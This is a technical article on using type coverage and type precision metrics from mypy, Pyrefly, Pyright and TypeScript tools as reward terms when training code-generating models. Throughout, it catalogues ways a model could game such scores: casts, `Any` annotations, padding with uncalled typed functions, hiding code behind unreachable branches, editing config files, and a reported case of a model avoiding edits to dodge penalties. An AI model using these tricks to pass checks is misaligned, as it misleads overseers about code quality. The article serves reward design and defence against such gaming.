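# Scoring how strongly code is typed: type precision and coverage metrics in rewards for code-generating models

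## Type checkers, escape hatches and rewards for code

Type precision and type coverage measure how much of a program's code has types, which are descriptions of data that a type checker can check for mistakes. Programming teams use these measures to track the slow conversion of untyped code into typed code. Developers who use automatic scores to train language models to write code could also include them in the reward. If a model is rewarded whenever its code passes a type checker, it can get the reward by switching the checker off. Adding a score for typing might remove the benefit of doing so.

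### What a type checker verifies

A type describes a set of values. For example, Python's `bool` contains only True and False, and `str` contains every piece of text. A type checker is a program that reads code without running it, works out a type for each expression and reports operations applied to values of the wrong type. A Java or C++ program with such errors normally won't run. Python and JavaScript check types only when an operation runs, so a mistake on a rarely used line can go unnoticed for years.

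Gradual typing lies between the two. It lets programmers mix typed and untyped code and choose how much to annotate. *Type system concepts*, part of Python's official specification for type annotations, gives the example of a dictionary whose keys have a checked type and whose values do not. TypeScript, a typed extension of JavaScript, works similarly. Such languages need a type for anything not yet given one, since otherwise the checker would have to reject most existing code. This unknown type is called `Any` in Python and `any` in TypeScript. In Python, `Any` stands for some particular type that the checker does not know, and the checker should report no error if at least one type would make the operation legal.

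Here is a function that adds a shipping fee to a list of prices. The fee arrives as text, say from a web form.

```python
def total_price(prices: list[int], shipping: str) -> int:
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    total = total + shipping
    return total
```

The fifth line adds text to a number. mypy, an open-source type checker for Python, reports errors of this sort as `Unsupported operand types for + ("int" and "str")`. The right repair is to convert the text, with `int(shipping)`. But a change to the first line also satisfies the checker:

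```python
def total_price(prices: list[int], shipping: Any) -> int:
```

mypy now reports nothing. The fifth line is as wrong as it was, and the call `total_price([500, 250], "99")` still crashes.

The mypy manual page *Dynamically typed code* describes `Any` as "a way to locally disable type checking", but the effect can spread. If a value has type `Any`, its attributes and the results of calling it usually do too. *Solver-based Gradual Type Migration* (2021), by Phipps-Costin, Anderson and colleagues, gives the formal reason why errors slip through: compatibility with the unknown type is not transitive. An integer and a boolean are each compatible with the unknown type, but not with each other. A text value can therefore pass through an `Any` into a place that should hold numbers, and the type checker reports no error at either step.

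Code can contain `Any` without anyone writing it. A parameter without an annotation counts as `Any`, a bare `list` counts as a list of `Any`, and values from a library without type information are usually typed as `Any` too. By default, mypy does not check the bodies of functions that have no annotations, so deleting all three annotations from the function above would also have removed the error.

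### Escape hatches and their legitimate uses

Pyre's *Types in Python*, the documentation of another Python checker, calls `Any` an escape hatch. The name suits every language feature that makes a checker accept code it has not verified. For Python, mypy's *Type inference and type annotations* and mypy's *Type narrowing* between them cover most of the list:

- `x: Any` allows every operation on `x`; some values, such as attributes that a program creates as it runs, have no more precise type, as mypy's *Common issues* concedes.
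- `cast(T, x)`, a cast, makes the checker treat `x` as a `T` without proof; it silences false alarms where the checker cannot follow correct code.
- `# type: ignore`, a suppression comment, hides the errors on one line; it suits a library whose published annotations are out of date.
- `# mypy: ignore-errors` hides every error in a file; the manual's example is a file of tests.
- `--ignore-missing-imports`, a setting, turns whatever comes from an unresolved import into `Any`; a project that depends on an untyped library may need it.

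TypeScript has close relatives of these, most of which appear in TypeScript's *Everyday Types*:

- `x: any` switches off checking for `x`; it can spare the programmer a very long type for one harmless line.
- `x as T`, a type assertion, is TypeScript's cast; TypeScript's *Unknown and Never* uses it on data parsed from JSON, a text format for exchanging data, whose shape the programmer knows.
- `x as any as T` forces a conversion that a single assertion would not allow; the rule against such conversions is sometimes too cautious.
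- `x!` removes the possibility that `x` is missing; it suits a value that the programmer knows to be there.
- `// @ts-ignore` hides the errors on the next line; a faulty library declaration can justify it, though University of Waterloo course notes list it under a warning to avoid everything on the page.

Rust, a compiled language that guarantees memory safety, has one main hatch:

- `unsafe { ... }` allows five operations that the compiler cannot verify as memory-safe, such as following a raw pointer; programs that talk to hardware, the operating system or C code need it.

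An unsafe block is narrower than `Any` because, as Rust's own textbook stresses, the compiler's other checks stay on inside it. The textbook also explains why even skilled programmers cannot always avoid such blocks. The standard library function `split_at_mut` cuts a sequence of values into two parts that the program can then change independently. This is harmless because the parts do not overlap, but the compiler detects only that both come from the same sequence, and it rejects the code. The library therefore uses an unsafe block, after checking that the cutting point lies within the sequence. Static analysis in general rejects some correct programs to avoid accepting incorrect ones. A score that counts escape hatches will therefore penalize `split_at_mut` as much as a careless shortcut, unless something besides the count distinguishes them.

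Code can also get around mypy without using `Any`, a cast or a comment. If a line asserts that a number is a string, mypy treats the code that follows as unreachable and by default does not check it. A programmer can also write a "type guard", a function whose return value tells mypy whether its argument has a given type, and make it always return true. mypy's manual says that this breaks type safety but is not a major concern, because anyone who takes the trouble to write a type guard presumably cares about types. That assumption is fair for people but much less safe for a model that training has rewarded for silencing the checker.

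### Type precision, and why `object` is not `Any`

To penalise weak typing, one first has to say when one type is weaker than another. Type precision is the standard answer. It is a partial order on types, which means that some pairs have a ranking and others have none. The unknown type is the least precise, and replacing an unknown part of a type with something concrete is a step up. Phipps-Costin and colleagues write S ⊑ T when S is less precise than T or identical to it. For example:

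- `Any` ⊑ `int`
- `list[Any]` ⊑ `list[str]`
- `tuple[Any, Any]` ⊑ `tuple[Any, str]` ⊑ `tuple[int, str]`

Neither `tuple[int, Any]` nor `tuple[Any, str]` is more precise than the other, because each is concrete where the other is unknown. Programs can be ordered the same way. One version of a program is more precise than another if the two differ only in their annotations and the first version's annotations are more precise. More precision is not always better, since a very precise type can rule out calls that used to work.

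A reward requires a number, which type coverage provides and an order does not. Type coverage is the share of counted items whose type is not `Any`. Depending on the tool, the items may be expressions, identifiers or declarations. The choice matters because expressions can inherit `Any` from a declaration. The changed function above has one `Any` among its declarations, but a longer function could have one such declaration and dozens of expressions that inherit the type from it.

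Python's `object` and TypeScript's `unknown` accept every value, as `Any` does, so a programmer can use them where the data could be anything. But the checker still restricts what the program can do with the value. It permits an operation on an `object` only if the operation is valid for every Python object, and very few are. The release notes for TypeScript 3.0, which introduced `unknown`, describe it as the type-safe counterpart of `any`: a program can only compare the value for equality until it has tested what the value is or asserted a type for it. If the parameter `shipping` in the example had the type `object`, the checker would again report the error on line five.

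For this reason mypy's manual recommends `object` over `Any` in cases of doubt. A sensible typing score should distinguish the two, and the definition of precision does, because `object` contains no unknown part. But it also places `object` as high in the order as `int`, even though `object` gives a reader almost no information about a value. Precision therefore measures whether the checker is on, but not how informative the types are.

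### Rewards for code

In reinforcement learning on code, the model writes several programs for the same task, a reward function scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring programs more likely. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* that GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each program's score with those of the others in its group. If every program in the group fails its tests, all the scores are zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

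That is one reason researchers reward things other than passed tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) awards 0.2 to a program that is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, 0.6 if it prints something, and the remaining 0.4 in proportion to the tests it passes. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) replaced the tests in the reward with the score from Pylint, a static checker that looks for errors and bad style. One of their two models, DiffuCoder, then solved 67.1% of the tasks in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 53.9% after training on test results. On the harder LiveCodeBench, it solved 15.5% with Pylint and 14.9% with tests. The second model benefited less. So a static checker can provide a useful reward, at least for models that fail most of their tests. Rewarding valid syntax alone left DiffuCoder at 7.3% on LiveCodeBench, about half its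 score with tests.

All these scores are proxies for code that works and that people can maintain. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter definition from earlier work by Skalse and others, which counts something as reward hacking only if raising the proxy score lowers the expected value of the real objective. The usual example in code, also cited in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), is a program with the test answers written into it. *SecureCodeRL*'s scale allows a milder version by giving 0.6 to a one-line program that prints "hello".

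Wang and colleagues argue that automatic checks are no harder to fool than human judges, because a check is narrow and gives the same score to quite different behaviour. For example, the shipping function produces zero type errors with either `int(shipping)` or `Any`. Gradual typing makes this worse by design. Under a principle called the gradual guarantee, removing annotations from a program should never produce new type errors, and a program with no annotations should produce none. Python's specification treats this as a guideline, not a strict requirement. But to the extent that it holds, a model rewarded only for the absence of type errors never loses reward by leaving out annotations. Adding tests to the reward helps little, because annotations normally don't affect how a Python program runs. A test may catch the crash if it supplies the fee as text, but it gives the model no reason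 to write annotations.

Hence the idea of a second score for typing, which can enter the reward in two ways. A gate is a condition that must hold before any other part of the reward counts: for instance, a program with type coverage below 95% gets zero, whatever its tests show. A penalty term is an amount subtracted from the reward in proportion to a measured fault, as in

reward = test score − λ × (1 − type coverage),

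where λ sets the price of weak typing. A strict gate shuts out a program that has to use an untyped library. A penalty lets the program pay for its one `Any` and go on, but it also lets a model buy its way out of typing if the price is too low. Gates can run in the other direction too. Masud and colleagues describe a method, Posterior-GRPO, in which a score for good reasoning counts only once the code has passed its tests.

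Penalising weak typing may remove the incentive to use escape hatches, or it may move the incentive to the new score. *Real time RL for Composer*, a report by the code editor company Cursor on how it trains its coding model, describes a shift of this kind in practice. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

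A model could exploit a typing score with an even smaller change. Suppose the reward subtracts points for every `Any`. The model can restore the correct declaration `shipping: str` and write the fifth line as `total = total + cast(int, shipping)`. mypy accepts this and no `Any` remains, but the program crashes as before because `cast` does not convert the value. The correct line, `total = total + int(shipping)`, gets the same score.

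## Python: mypy's strict mode and its report of Any expressions

mypy could supply a typing score in two ways. Its strict mode, which turns more typing omissions into errors, could serve as a gate. Its Any-expression report, which gives the share of a program's expressions that have some type other than `Any`, could set the size of a penalty. Strict mode and the report often disagree, as a very small function shows:

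```python
def row_count(rows: Any) -> int:
    return rows["n"]
```

The function looks up the entry `"n"` in `rows` and returns it. Nothing tells mypy what `rows` is or what the entry contains.

### What strict mode forbids

mypy's manual lists thirteen flags that `--strict` switches on:

- `--disallow-untyped-defs` and `--disallow-incomplete-defs` reject functions that have no annotations, or only some.
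- `--check-untyped-defs` makes mypy check the bodies of unannotated functions.
- `--disallow-untyped-calls` and `--disallow-untyped-decorators` reject annotated code that calls an unannotated function or uses one as a wrapper.
- `--disallow-any-generics` rejects a bare `list` or `dict` whose contents have no stated type.
- `--disallow-subclassing-any` rejects a class whose parent has type `Any`, and `--warn-return-any` rejects a function that returns `Any` after declaring something else.
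- `--warn-redundant-casts` and `--warn-unused-ignores` report casts and suppression comments that have no effect.
- `--strict-equality` rejects comparisons that can never be true, such as `42 == 'no'`, while `--no-implicit-reexport` and `--extra-checks` tighten the rules for imports and a few rare constructs.

The list can change between releases, but mypy's notes for versions 2.2 and 2.3, both from July 2026, mention no change to it.

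`row_count` fails strict mode, because it returns an `Any` where it declares an `int`. mypy's *Error codes for optional checks* has an example of the same kind. The obvious repair is to find out what `rows` contains and declare it. But weakening the return type also gets rid of the error:

```python
def row_count(rows: Any) -> Any:
```

None of the thirteen flags reports an explicit `Any`, so this version passes. For the same reason, strict mode rejects `list` but accepts the equivalent `list[Any]`. According to the manual, strict mode mainly looks for inadvertent mistakes, and it catches type errors as long as nobody has deliberately bypassed the checker, for example with a cast.

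Four further flags restrict `Any` itself, and strict mode leaves all of them off:

| Flag | What it forbids | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| `--disallow-any-explicit` | writing `Any` in an annotation | an `Any` that comes from inference or from a library |
| `--disallow-any-expr` | expressions whose type is `Any` or contains it | an `Any` that goes straight into a cast or an annotated variable |
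| `--disallow-any-unimported` | types that become `Any` because mypy did not follow an import | every other `Any` |
| `--disallow-any-decorated` | `Any` in a function's signature once a decorator has wrapped it | functions without decorators |

`--disallow-any-expr` is by far the strictest of mypy's flags against `Any`. In mypy's tests, it reports an error for a value of type `List[Any]`, which most of the measures below would accept. The same tests include an unannotated function whose body produces no error, so the flag needs to be combined with `--disallow-untyped-defs`. Requiring code to pass this check is a heavy burden, because a program that reads JSON has to cast or annotate every value as soon as it arrives, even if the programmer doesn't know its shape.

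Even with all these flags on, mypy accepts the faulty line from the end of the previous section, `total = total + cast(int, shipping)`, because the line contains no `Any` and the cast is not redundant, since `shipping` is a `str`. Code can also pass by suppressing errors with comments. `--warn-unused-ignores` reports only the ignore comments that hide nothing, and a comment beginning `# mypy:` can change the checker's options from inside the file. Anyone who uses strict mode as a pass/fail check should therefore strip such comments before running mypy, or count each one as a fault.

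### How the Any-expression report counts

The option `--any-exprs-report` writes two tables. The main one, `any-exprs.txt`, gives for each file the number of Anys, the number of counted expressions, and the coverage:

coverage = (total − Any) / total

To get the total for this figure, mypy counts every parameter type and the return type in each function's signature. In the body, it counts names, attributes, calls, lookups such as `rows["n"]`, comparisons and operations such as `a + b`. It does not count literals (numbers, strings, `True`, `False` and `None`).

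mypy then classifies each counted item as "precise", "imprecise" or "any". An item is imprecise if its type contains an `Any`, as `list[Any]` does. The reporting code adds all three classes to get the total and subtracts only the "any" items to get the number covered, so imprecise items count as covered. A reference to a function with an `Any` in its signature counts as precise rather than imprecise, because, according to a comment in the code, such references "generally don't mean trouble".

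For `row_count`, as first written, the count goes as follows:

1. The parameter type of `rows` is `Any`.
2. The return type is `int`, which is precise.
3. `rows["n"]` is `Any`, because a lookup in an `Any` gives another `Any`.
4. The name `rows` inside that lookup is `Any`.

The literal `"n"` does not count as an `Any`, so the function has 3 Anys in 4 expressions and a coverage of 25%. If the programmer declares `rows: dict[str, Any]`, a dictionary with text keys and values of any type, the parameter and the name `rows` become imprecise, and only the lookup remains `Any`. Coverage rises to 75%, although mypy has no more information than before about the function's return value.

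The same rules give the other rows of this table.

| Parameter and return type | Returned expression | Anys / counted | Coverage | Passes `--strict` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rows: Any`, `-> Any` | `rows["n"]` | 4 / 4 | 0% | yes |
| `rows: Any`, `-> int` | `rows["n"]` | 3 / 4 | 25% | no |
| `rows: Any`, `-> int` | `cast(int, rows["n"])` | 3 / 5 | 40% | yes |
| `rows: Any`, `-> int` | `cast(dict[str, int], rows)["n"]` | 2 / 5 | 60% | yes |
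| `rows: dict[str, Any]`, `-> int` | `rows["n"]` | 1 / 4 | 75% | no |
| `rows: dict[str, Any]`, `-> int` | `cast(int, rows["n"])` | 1 / 5 | 80% | yes |
| `rows: dict[str, int]`, `-> int` | `rows["n"]` | 0 / 4 | 100% | yes |
| no annotations | `rows["n"]` | 0 / 0 | 100% (total) | no |

So a function can pass strict mode with a coverage of 0% and fail it with 75%.

A cast raises the score without removing the `Any` under it. mypy counts the cast as one more expression, with the type the programmer asked for, and still counts the expressions inside it. In the first version, `cast(int, rows["n"])` therefore lowers the share of `Any` expressions from 3 in 4 to 3 in 5. Casting earlier, with `cast(dict[str, int], rows)`, improves the score more because it stops the `Any` from spreading into the lookup. In a longer function, a single cast near the top could make dozens of later expressions precise.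 This is good practice if `rows` really is a dictionary of numbers. Otherwise, the score still rises, but all of those expressions have a false type.

The function in the last row of the table has no annotations, and the report counts neither the bodies nor the signatures of such functions. If a file contains nothing else, the report omits it, and the total stays at its initial value of 100%. mypy's own tests include an unannotated function for which every count of `Any` is zero. The `--check-untyped-defs` flag makes mypy check the body for errors, but the report still skips it.

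Mypy counts each line it considers unreachable as a single `Any`, however much the line contains. In another of those tests, a function prints its argument, stops at `assert False`, and has one more `print` after that. The report shows 1 `Any` in 6 expressions, or 83.33% coverage. Without the unreachable line, it shows 0 in 5.

Counting dead lines is useful because mypy can mistake live code for dead code. It treats a variable named `MYPY` as true even if the program sets it to false, so that programmers can write code meant only for the checker. Code under `if not MYPY:` can therefore run unchecked. A model could hide a whole calculation there, and strict mode would not flag it, since it does not turn on `--warn-unreachable`. The report would still count one `Any` per line, but that may be fewer than the same code would get if mypy checked it. For example, a reachable `return rows["n"]`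 with `rows: Any` contains two.

### Where the Anys come from, and which lines have them

The second table, `types-of-anys.txt`, groups Anys by origin. The main columns are "Unannotated" (a parameter without a type), "Explicit" (someone wrote `Any`), "Unimported" (a library mypy could not find), "Omitted Generics" (a bare `list`) and "Error" (mypy could not determine a type because of a mistake in the code). Two more columns cover technicalities of mypy.

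This table is in some ways a better basis for a reward than the coverage figure. A designer could penalize explicit Anys in full and ignore those from a missing library, which the model may be unable to control. The table also counts Anys nested inside other types. Under the counting rules, `row_count` has three explicit Anys with either `rows: Any` or `rows: dict[str, Any]`, so the change that raised coverage from 25% to 75% does not improve this count. Some suppressed errors also appear in the table. In mypy's test file, one line calls a function that does not exist and hides the error with `# type: ignore`, but the line still adds three Anys to the "Error" column.

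The table's weakness is that it also counts `Any` inside function types. Each time a program mentions a library function with `Any` in its signature, the count goes up, even if the call is safe.

A separate option, `--lineprecision-report`, classifies physical lines as precise, imprecise, any, empty or unanalysed. A line with several expressions gets the worst class among them. Unlike the Any-expression report, this one covers unannotated functions. In mypy's *check-reports.test*, a two-line unannotated function is counted as two lines of `Any`, and `row_count` would also be counted as `Any` without its annotations. The report also marks a call as `Any` if it passes an argument to a parameter of type `Any`. In the same test file, a function `f` has an optional second parameter of type `Any`, so the report counts the line `f(1)` as precise but not `f(1, 2)`.

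Layout affects line counts. A model could put all its untyped work on one long line and spread a well-typed call over ten. Running an automatic formatter on every program before scoring would prevent most of this, but it would add another tool to the training loop.

Adding `# mypy: ignore-errors` to a file doesn't lower any of these figures unless the types themselves change. Only mypy's simplest report, `--linecount-report`, which counts annotated functions, sets its count to zero for a file whose errors are ignored.

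### Closing the gaps

The easiest gap to close is the report's omission of unannotated functions. `--disallow-untyped-defs`, which is part of strict mode, rejects any function that lacks annotations. A model can satisfy the flag by writing `Any` everywhere, but the report then counts the function and coverage falls, so the flag and the report work much better together than alone. Treating an empty count as 0% instead of 100% would not be enough, because one annotated helper makes the count non-empty and leaves the rest of the file uncounted.

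If a model seldom writes annotations early in training, nearly all its programs fail the gate, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every program scores zero. A designer could begin with a penalty for each unannotated function and turn it into a gate later.

For nested Anys, the repair is to subtract imprecise items as well:

stricter coverage = (total − Any − imprecise) / total

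mypy already holds the necessary number but does not print it in `any-exprs.txt`, so a trainer would have to change a few lines of the reporting code. `row_count` with `dict[str, Any]` then falls from 75% to 25%, the same as with a plain `Any`. This goes too far in the other direction. `dict[str, Any]` is more precise than `Any`, and it does let mypy catch some mistakes, such as using a number as a key. Giving imprecise items half credit would put the function at 50%. mypy's report in Cobertura format, which is meant for test-coverage tools, has something similar: it marks an imprecise line as covered but gives it only half of a secondary score.

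Dilution, which means raising the ratio by adding well-typed material, is harder to deal with. Suppose a program has 10 Anys in 40 expressions, a coverage of 75%. The model adds this function, which nothing ever calls:

```python
def add_1(a: int, b: int) -> int:
    return a + b
```

It contributes six precise expressions: two parameters, the return type, the sum and the two names in it. Ten copies under different names contribute 60. The program now has 10 Anys in 100 expressions and a coverage of 90%, although every `Any` is still there. In general, a program with *a* Anys among *n* expressions reaches a coverage of *c* once it has gained

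k = a / (1 − c) − n

precise expressions. To get the same program past a gate at 95%, the model needs 160 of them, or 27 copies of `add_1`. All of them pass strict mode, and since nothing calls them they cannot fail a test. Dilution also happens innocently, when a program has a lot of ordinary, well-typed code around one bad spot.

Penalizing the absolute number of Anys removes the incentive to pad a program with typed code, because ten Anys receive the same penalty however much code surrounds them. It also tends to penalize long programs more. A program that handles many kinds of outside data may need more Anys than one that adds up prices, so a model has a reason to leave features out. The count also depends on style. Each mention of a variable of type `Any` adds to the penalty, so a model would learn to cast the variable once, immediately, with or without checking that the cast is correct.

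Setting an allowance of Anys for each task reduces the penalty on longer programs. The designer could base the allowance on, perhaps, the number of Anys in a good reference solution, and penalize only the excess. Someone then has to write or collect typed solutions, and each needless `Any` in a reference lets the model use one more without penalty. With GRPO, absolute counts may be enough, because all the programs in a group solve the same task, which makes comparing their counts fair or roughly fair.

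mypy has no flag that forbids casts, so a scorer has to find them in the source text and charge for them separately. This penalises some correct programs, but in Python there is often an alternative that makes the type true at run time:

```python
def row_count(rows: dict[str, object]) -> int:
    n = rows["n"]
    if not isinstance(n, int):
        raise TypeError("n is not a number")
    return n
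```

This version has no Anys or casts, passes strict mode and has 100% coverage. If the data is wrong, it fails immediately with a clear message. However, banning casts makes the code three lines longer and adds a little work to every call.

A smaller drawback is that mypy cannot produce reports when it checks code in parallel. Parallel checking, introduced in mypy 2.0, made checking some large projects up to five times faster with eight worker processes. Losing it hardly matters for short exercises, since a trainer can run many separate copies of mypy. It would matter more for agents that work in large codebases, where one program takes long to check.

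### Pyrefly and Pyright count declarations

Other Python checkers measure coverage differently, so a threshold tuned on mypy's figures would mean something else with another tool. Some big users have been moving to these checkers. Google replaced its own checker with Meta's Pyrefly, according to InfoQ's *Google Adopts Pyrefly for Faster, More Accurate Python Type Checking* (2026). Marsh (2026), in *ty 1.0*, reports that another new checker, ty, is now the default at OpenAI.

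Pyrefly's coverage command counts only places where an annotation could stand: parameters, return types, class attributes and variables at the top level of a file. It reports two percentages. "Coverage" is the share of these places that have an annotation, and an `Any` is as good as anything else. "Strict coverage" leaves out annotations whose type is `Any` or contains it. `row_count` has two such places, and they score as follows:

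| Version of `row_count` | mypy coverage | Pyrefly coverage | Pyrefly strict coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| no annotations | 100% (nothing counted) | 0% | 0% |
| `rows: Any`, `-> int` | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| `rows: dict[str, Any]`, `-> int` | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| `rows: dict[str, int]`, `-> int` | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Strict coverage handles both nested Anys and missing annotations without any fixes, but it doesn't measure function bodies. A cast in the body changes neither percentage, and a parameter of type `Any` counts the same whether the code uses it once or fifty times. Pyrefly's *What's type-coverage, and why should I care?* explains that the metric ignores local variables because a library's users never deal with them. That makes sense for a library's maintainers, but a reward for code that works also has to account for what happens inside functions.

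Pyrefly also counts only public names, which in Python normally means names without a leading underscore. Renaming a badly typed helper from `parse` to `_parse` therefore removes it from the score. Adding public copies of `add_1` still dilutes the badly typed code, because each copy adds three well-typed places.

Python allows a stub, a separate file that contains only the type signatures of a module. If Pyrefly finds a stub, it skips the module itself. A model that can create files could therefore also score well by writing a precise stub for an untyped module, even if the signatures were wrong. The setting `--prefer-stubs=false` makes Pyrefly count both the stub and the module. Pyrefly's JSON report lists suppression comments alongside the coverage figures, so a reward designer can get both from a single run.

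Pyright, Microsoft's checker, has an older measure called type completeness, the percentage of a library's public symbols whose types are fully known. The Python typing documentation's *Testing and Ensuring Type Annotation Quality* recommends it to library authors and notes that it also excludes private names. Type completeness counts whole symbols, so a partly annotated function counts as incomplete. Pyrefly's article on the numerical library NumPy gives the example of a module with two functions, one complete and one that lacks only its return type. The module scores 50%, while counting each place for an annotation separately would give two out of three.

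If a class has an attribute of unknown type, every function that returns the class also counts as unknown. According to Pyrefly's article on pandas, a library for data tables, the score therefore depends heavily on a few central classes, and pandas will score low as long as `Series` is incomplete, whatever else its developers do. This makes the measure useful for deciding which class to annotate next, but a poor training signal for short programs, since a solution with only one function can only score 0% or 100%.

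## TypeScript: strict mode, the type-coverage counter and what coding agents write

Like mypy, the TypeScript compiler has a strict mode, and a separate tool called type-coverage calculates a coverage percentage, comparable to mypy's report. Researchers have counted how often coding agents write `any` in TypeScript, which gives some idea of what a penalty would have to correct.

### What the compiler's strict mode forbids

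The option `strict` switches on nine checks, which TypeScript's *TSConfig Reference* describes one by one. Two of them do most of the work:

- `noImplicitAny` reports an error where the compiler would otherwise infer `any` for lack of an annotation. In the reference's example, a function calls `s.subtr(3)` on its parameter `s`. The method name is a misspelling of `substr`, but without this option the compiler accepts it, because `s` has no annotation and so counts as `any`.
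- `strictNullChecks` gives `null` and `undefined`, the values that stand for missing data, types of their own. If a program searches a list for a user and then reads that user's age, the compiler reports that the user is possibly `undefined`, since the search may find nobody.

The other seven strict-mode options are narrower. For example, one gives caught errors the type `unknown` instead of `any`, and another reports class fields that the constructor never sets. `strictFunctionTypes` rejects some unsafe assignments between functions by comparing their parameter types more strictly, but only where the programmer has used function syntax. The same assignments pass in method syntax, because the TypeScript team found that many existing class hierarchies would have failed the check.

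Programmers had to switch strict mode on themselves until TypeScript 6.0 made it the default. *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (Microsoft, 2026) confirms that version 7.0, released as stable in July 2026, keeps that default. Version 7.1 was still a release candidate on 4 December 2026 (Rosenwasser, 2026, *Announcing TypeScript 7.1 RC*). With strict mode on by default, generated code has to pass all nine checks unless the project's settings file, `tsconfig.json`, turns some of them off. A model that can edit this file could turn checks off itself, so a trainer should supply the file and discard any changes the model makes to it.

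As in mypy, a written-out `any` passes every one of these checks. There are two ways to get rid of the error that `noImplicitAny` reports in the example above. One is to declare `s: string`, after which the compiler also finds the misspelling. The other is this:

```ts
function fn(s: any) {
  console.log(s.subtr(3));
}
```

The compiler now accepts the misspelt method, and also the call `fn(42)`.

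Strict mode also fails to catch some missing values. If a type allows arbitrary keys, as a type for environment variables might, the compiler assumes that every key exists. Reading `env.NODE_ENV` then gives a `string`, even if the variable is not set. The option `noUncheckedIndexedAccess` changes the type to `string | undefined`, but strict mode does not enable it.

### Lint rules against any

A linter reports patterns that a team has decided to ban, whether or not the compiler accepts them. The usual linter for TypeScript is ESLint with a plugin called typescript-eslint. typescript-eslint's *Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript* recommends two kinds of rule for `any`:

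- `no-explicit-any` reports each `any` in the source text, including the one inside `any[]`.
- The `no-unsafe-*` rules report what a program does with a value of type `any`: assigning it to a variable, passing it to a function, returning it, calling it or reading one of its properties.

The `no-unsafe-*` rules are needed to catch an `any` that the programmer didn't write. For example, the built-in `JSON.parse`, which turns JSON text into data, returns `any`, and `noImplicitAny` does not flag it. Because the `no-unsafe-*` rules need type information, they come with the `recommendedTypeChecked` preset, while `no-explicit-any` is in the simpler `recommended` preset.

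typescript-eslint's *no-explicit-any* describes an option, `fixToUnknown`, that automatically replaces a written-out `any` with `unknown`. A reward designer could use it to sort needless uses of `any` from the rest. If the program still compiles after the replacement, `unknown` would have done just as well and the model could have used it at no cost. If new errors appear, they mark the places where the program does something unverified with the value. Some of those places are legitimate, but a penalty for needless uses alone would rarely be unfair.

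Comments can turn off all of these checks. `// eslint-disable-next-line` hides a lint error, and `// @ts-ignore` hides a compiler error. Another typescript-eslint rule bans `@ts-ignore` and its whole-file version, `@ts-nocheck`, but allows `@ts-expect-error` if a description of at least three characters follows. This usefully encourages people to explain themselves, but a model can satisfy the rule by writing "fix", so a scorer would have to count the comments and ignore the explanations.

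### How type-coverage counts

Lint rules produce a list of faults. The tool *type-coverage* produces a ratio:

coverage = identifiers whose type is not `any` / all identifiers

Identifiers are the names of variables, functions, properties and types in a program. Keywords such as `number` and `any` are not identifiers. The tool counts the names inside calls, sums and square-bracket lookups but, unlike mypy's report, not those expressions themselves. CodeChecks' *TypeCov* builds on the tool to fail proposed changes that fall below a chosen percentage.

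The following file adds up the prices in a list that arrives as JSON text.

```ts
function total(text: string): number {
  const items: any[] = JSON.parse(text);
  let sum = 0;
  for (const item of items) {
    sum += item.price;
  }
  return sum;
}
```

For the text `[{"price": 5}, {"price": 10}]`, the function returns 15. If the prices are in quotation marks, JavaScript joins them as text and the function returns "0510", although its signature gives the return type as `number`. The compiler accepts the file in strict mode.

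The file has 13 identifiers, counting repeats:

1. `total`, both mentions of `text`, `JSON`, `parse` and the three mentions of `sum` have proper types. That makes eight. (`parse` is a function, so its type is a function type, even though calling it gives an `any`.)
2. The two mentions of `items` have the type `any[]`, a list of `any`.
3. The two mentions of `item`, and `price`, have the type `any`.

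In normal mode, only the last three count against the file, so coverage is 10/13, or 77%. A function that only returned `items[0]` would reach 100%, because the `any` it returns has no name.

The tool's strict mode, which is unrelated to the compiler's, adds several rules. One counts a type as `any` if one of its type arguments is `any`, as in `any[]` or `Promise<any>` (the type of a result that will arrive later). The two mentions of `items` now count as `any`, so coverage falls to 8/13, or 62%. Another rule counts `Object` and `{}` as `any`, since they give almost no information about a value. OpenTau, a research system, goes further and gives each kind of uninformative type its own penalty.

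Strict mode also counts non-null assertions (`x!`) and most type assertions as uncovered. Otherwise, a model could write `loggedInUser!.age` to silence the compiler error about the missing user without lowering its coverage score.

The tool exempts an assertion as harmless if TypeScript would have allowed the assignment without it. It also exempts `x as unknown`, according to a comparison of two releases by Socket, a site that tracks changes in software packages. Because every type is assignable to `any`, the tool originally exempted `x as any` too, although it is the most dangerous assertion. Another comparison, on Socket's *type-coverage-core* page, shows that the developers later removed that exemption.

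### Six versions of one file

A model rewarded for higher coverage can change the declaration of `items` in several ways. The table shows each version's score under the rules above and whether the lint rules report anything. The versions with `Item` begin with an interface, a named description of an object's fields. These versions have three more identifiers, because `Item` appears twice and `price` appears one additional time.

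| Version | Normal mode | Strict mode | `no-explicit-any` | `no-unsafe-*` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `items: any[] = JSON.parse(text)` | 10/13 (77%) | 8/13 (62%) | error | error |
| `items: any = JSON.parse(text)` | 8/13 (62%) | 8/13 (62%) | error | error |
| `items: Item[] = JSON.parse(text)`, where `price` is `any` | 14/16 (88%) | 14/16 (88%) | error | error |
| `items = JSON.parse(text) as unknown as Item[]`, where `price` is `number` | 16/16 (100%) | 16/17 (94%) | passes | passes |
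| `items: Item[] = JSON.parse(text)`, where `price` is `number` | 16/16 (100%) | 16/16 (100%) | passes | error |
| checks at run time (below) | 18/21 (86%) | 17/21 (81%) | passes | error |

The compiler accepts all six in strict mode. The first five return "0510" when the prices are text.

The interface with a field of type `any` is a cosmetic wrapper because the data inside it is as unchecked as before. It raises the strict score from 62% to 88% because `item` and `items` now have named types, and strict mode checks for `any` inside type arguments but not inside fields. The gain could be larger in a longer program, where functions could pass an `Item` around many times and each mention would count as covered until a function read the price.

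The double assertion gets full marks in normal mode. In strict mode, asserting to `unknown` carries no penalty, and asserting from `unknown` to `Item[]` counts as one uncovered item. That is a small penalty for turning off the checks on everything that comes out of the list, and it lowers the coverage percentage even less in a longer file.

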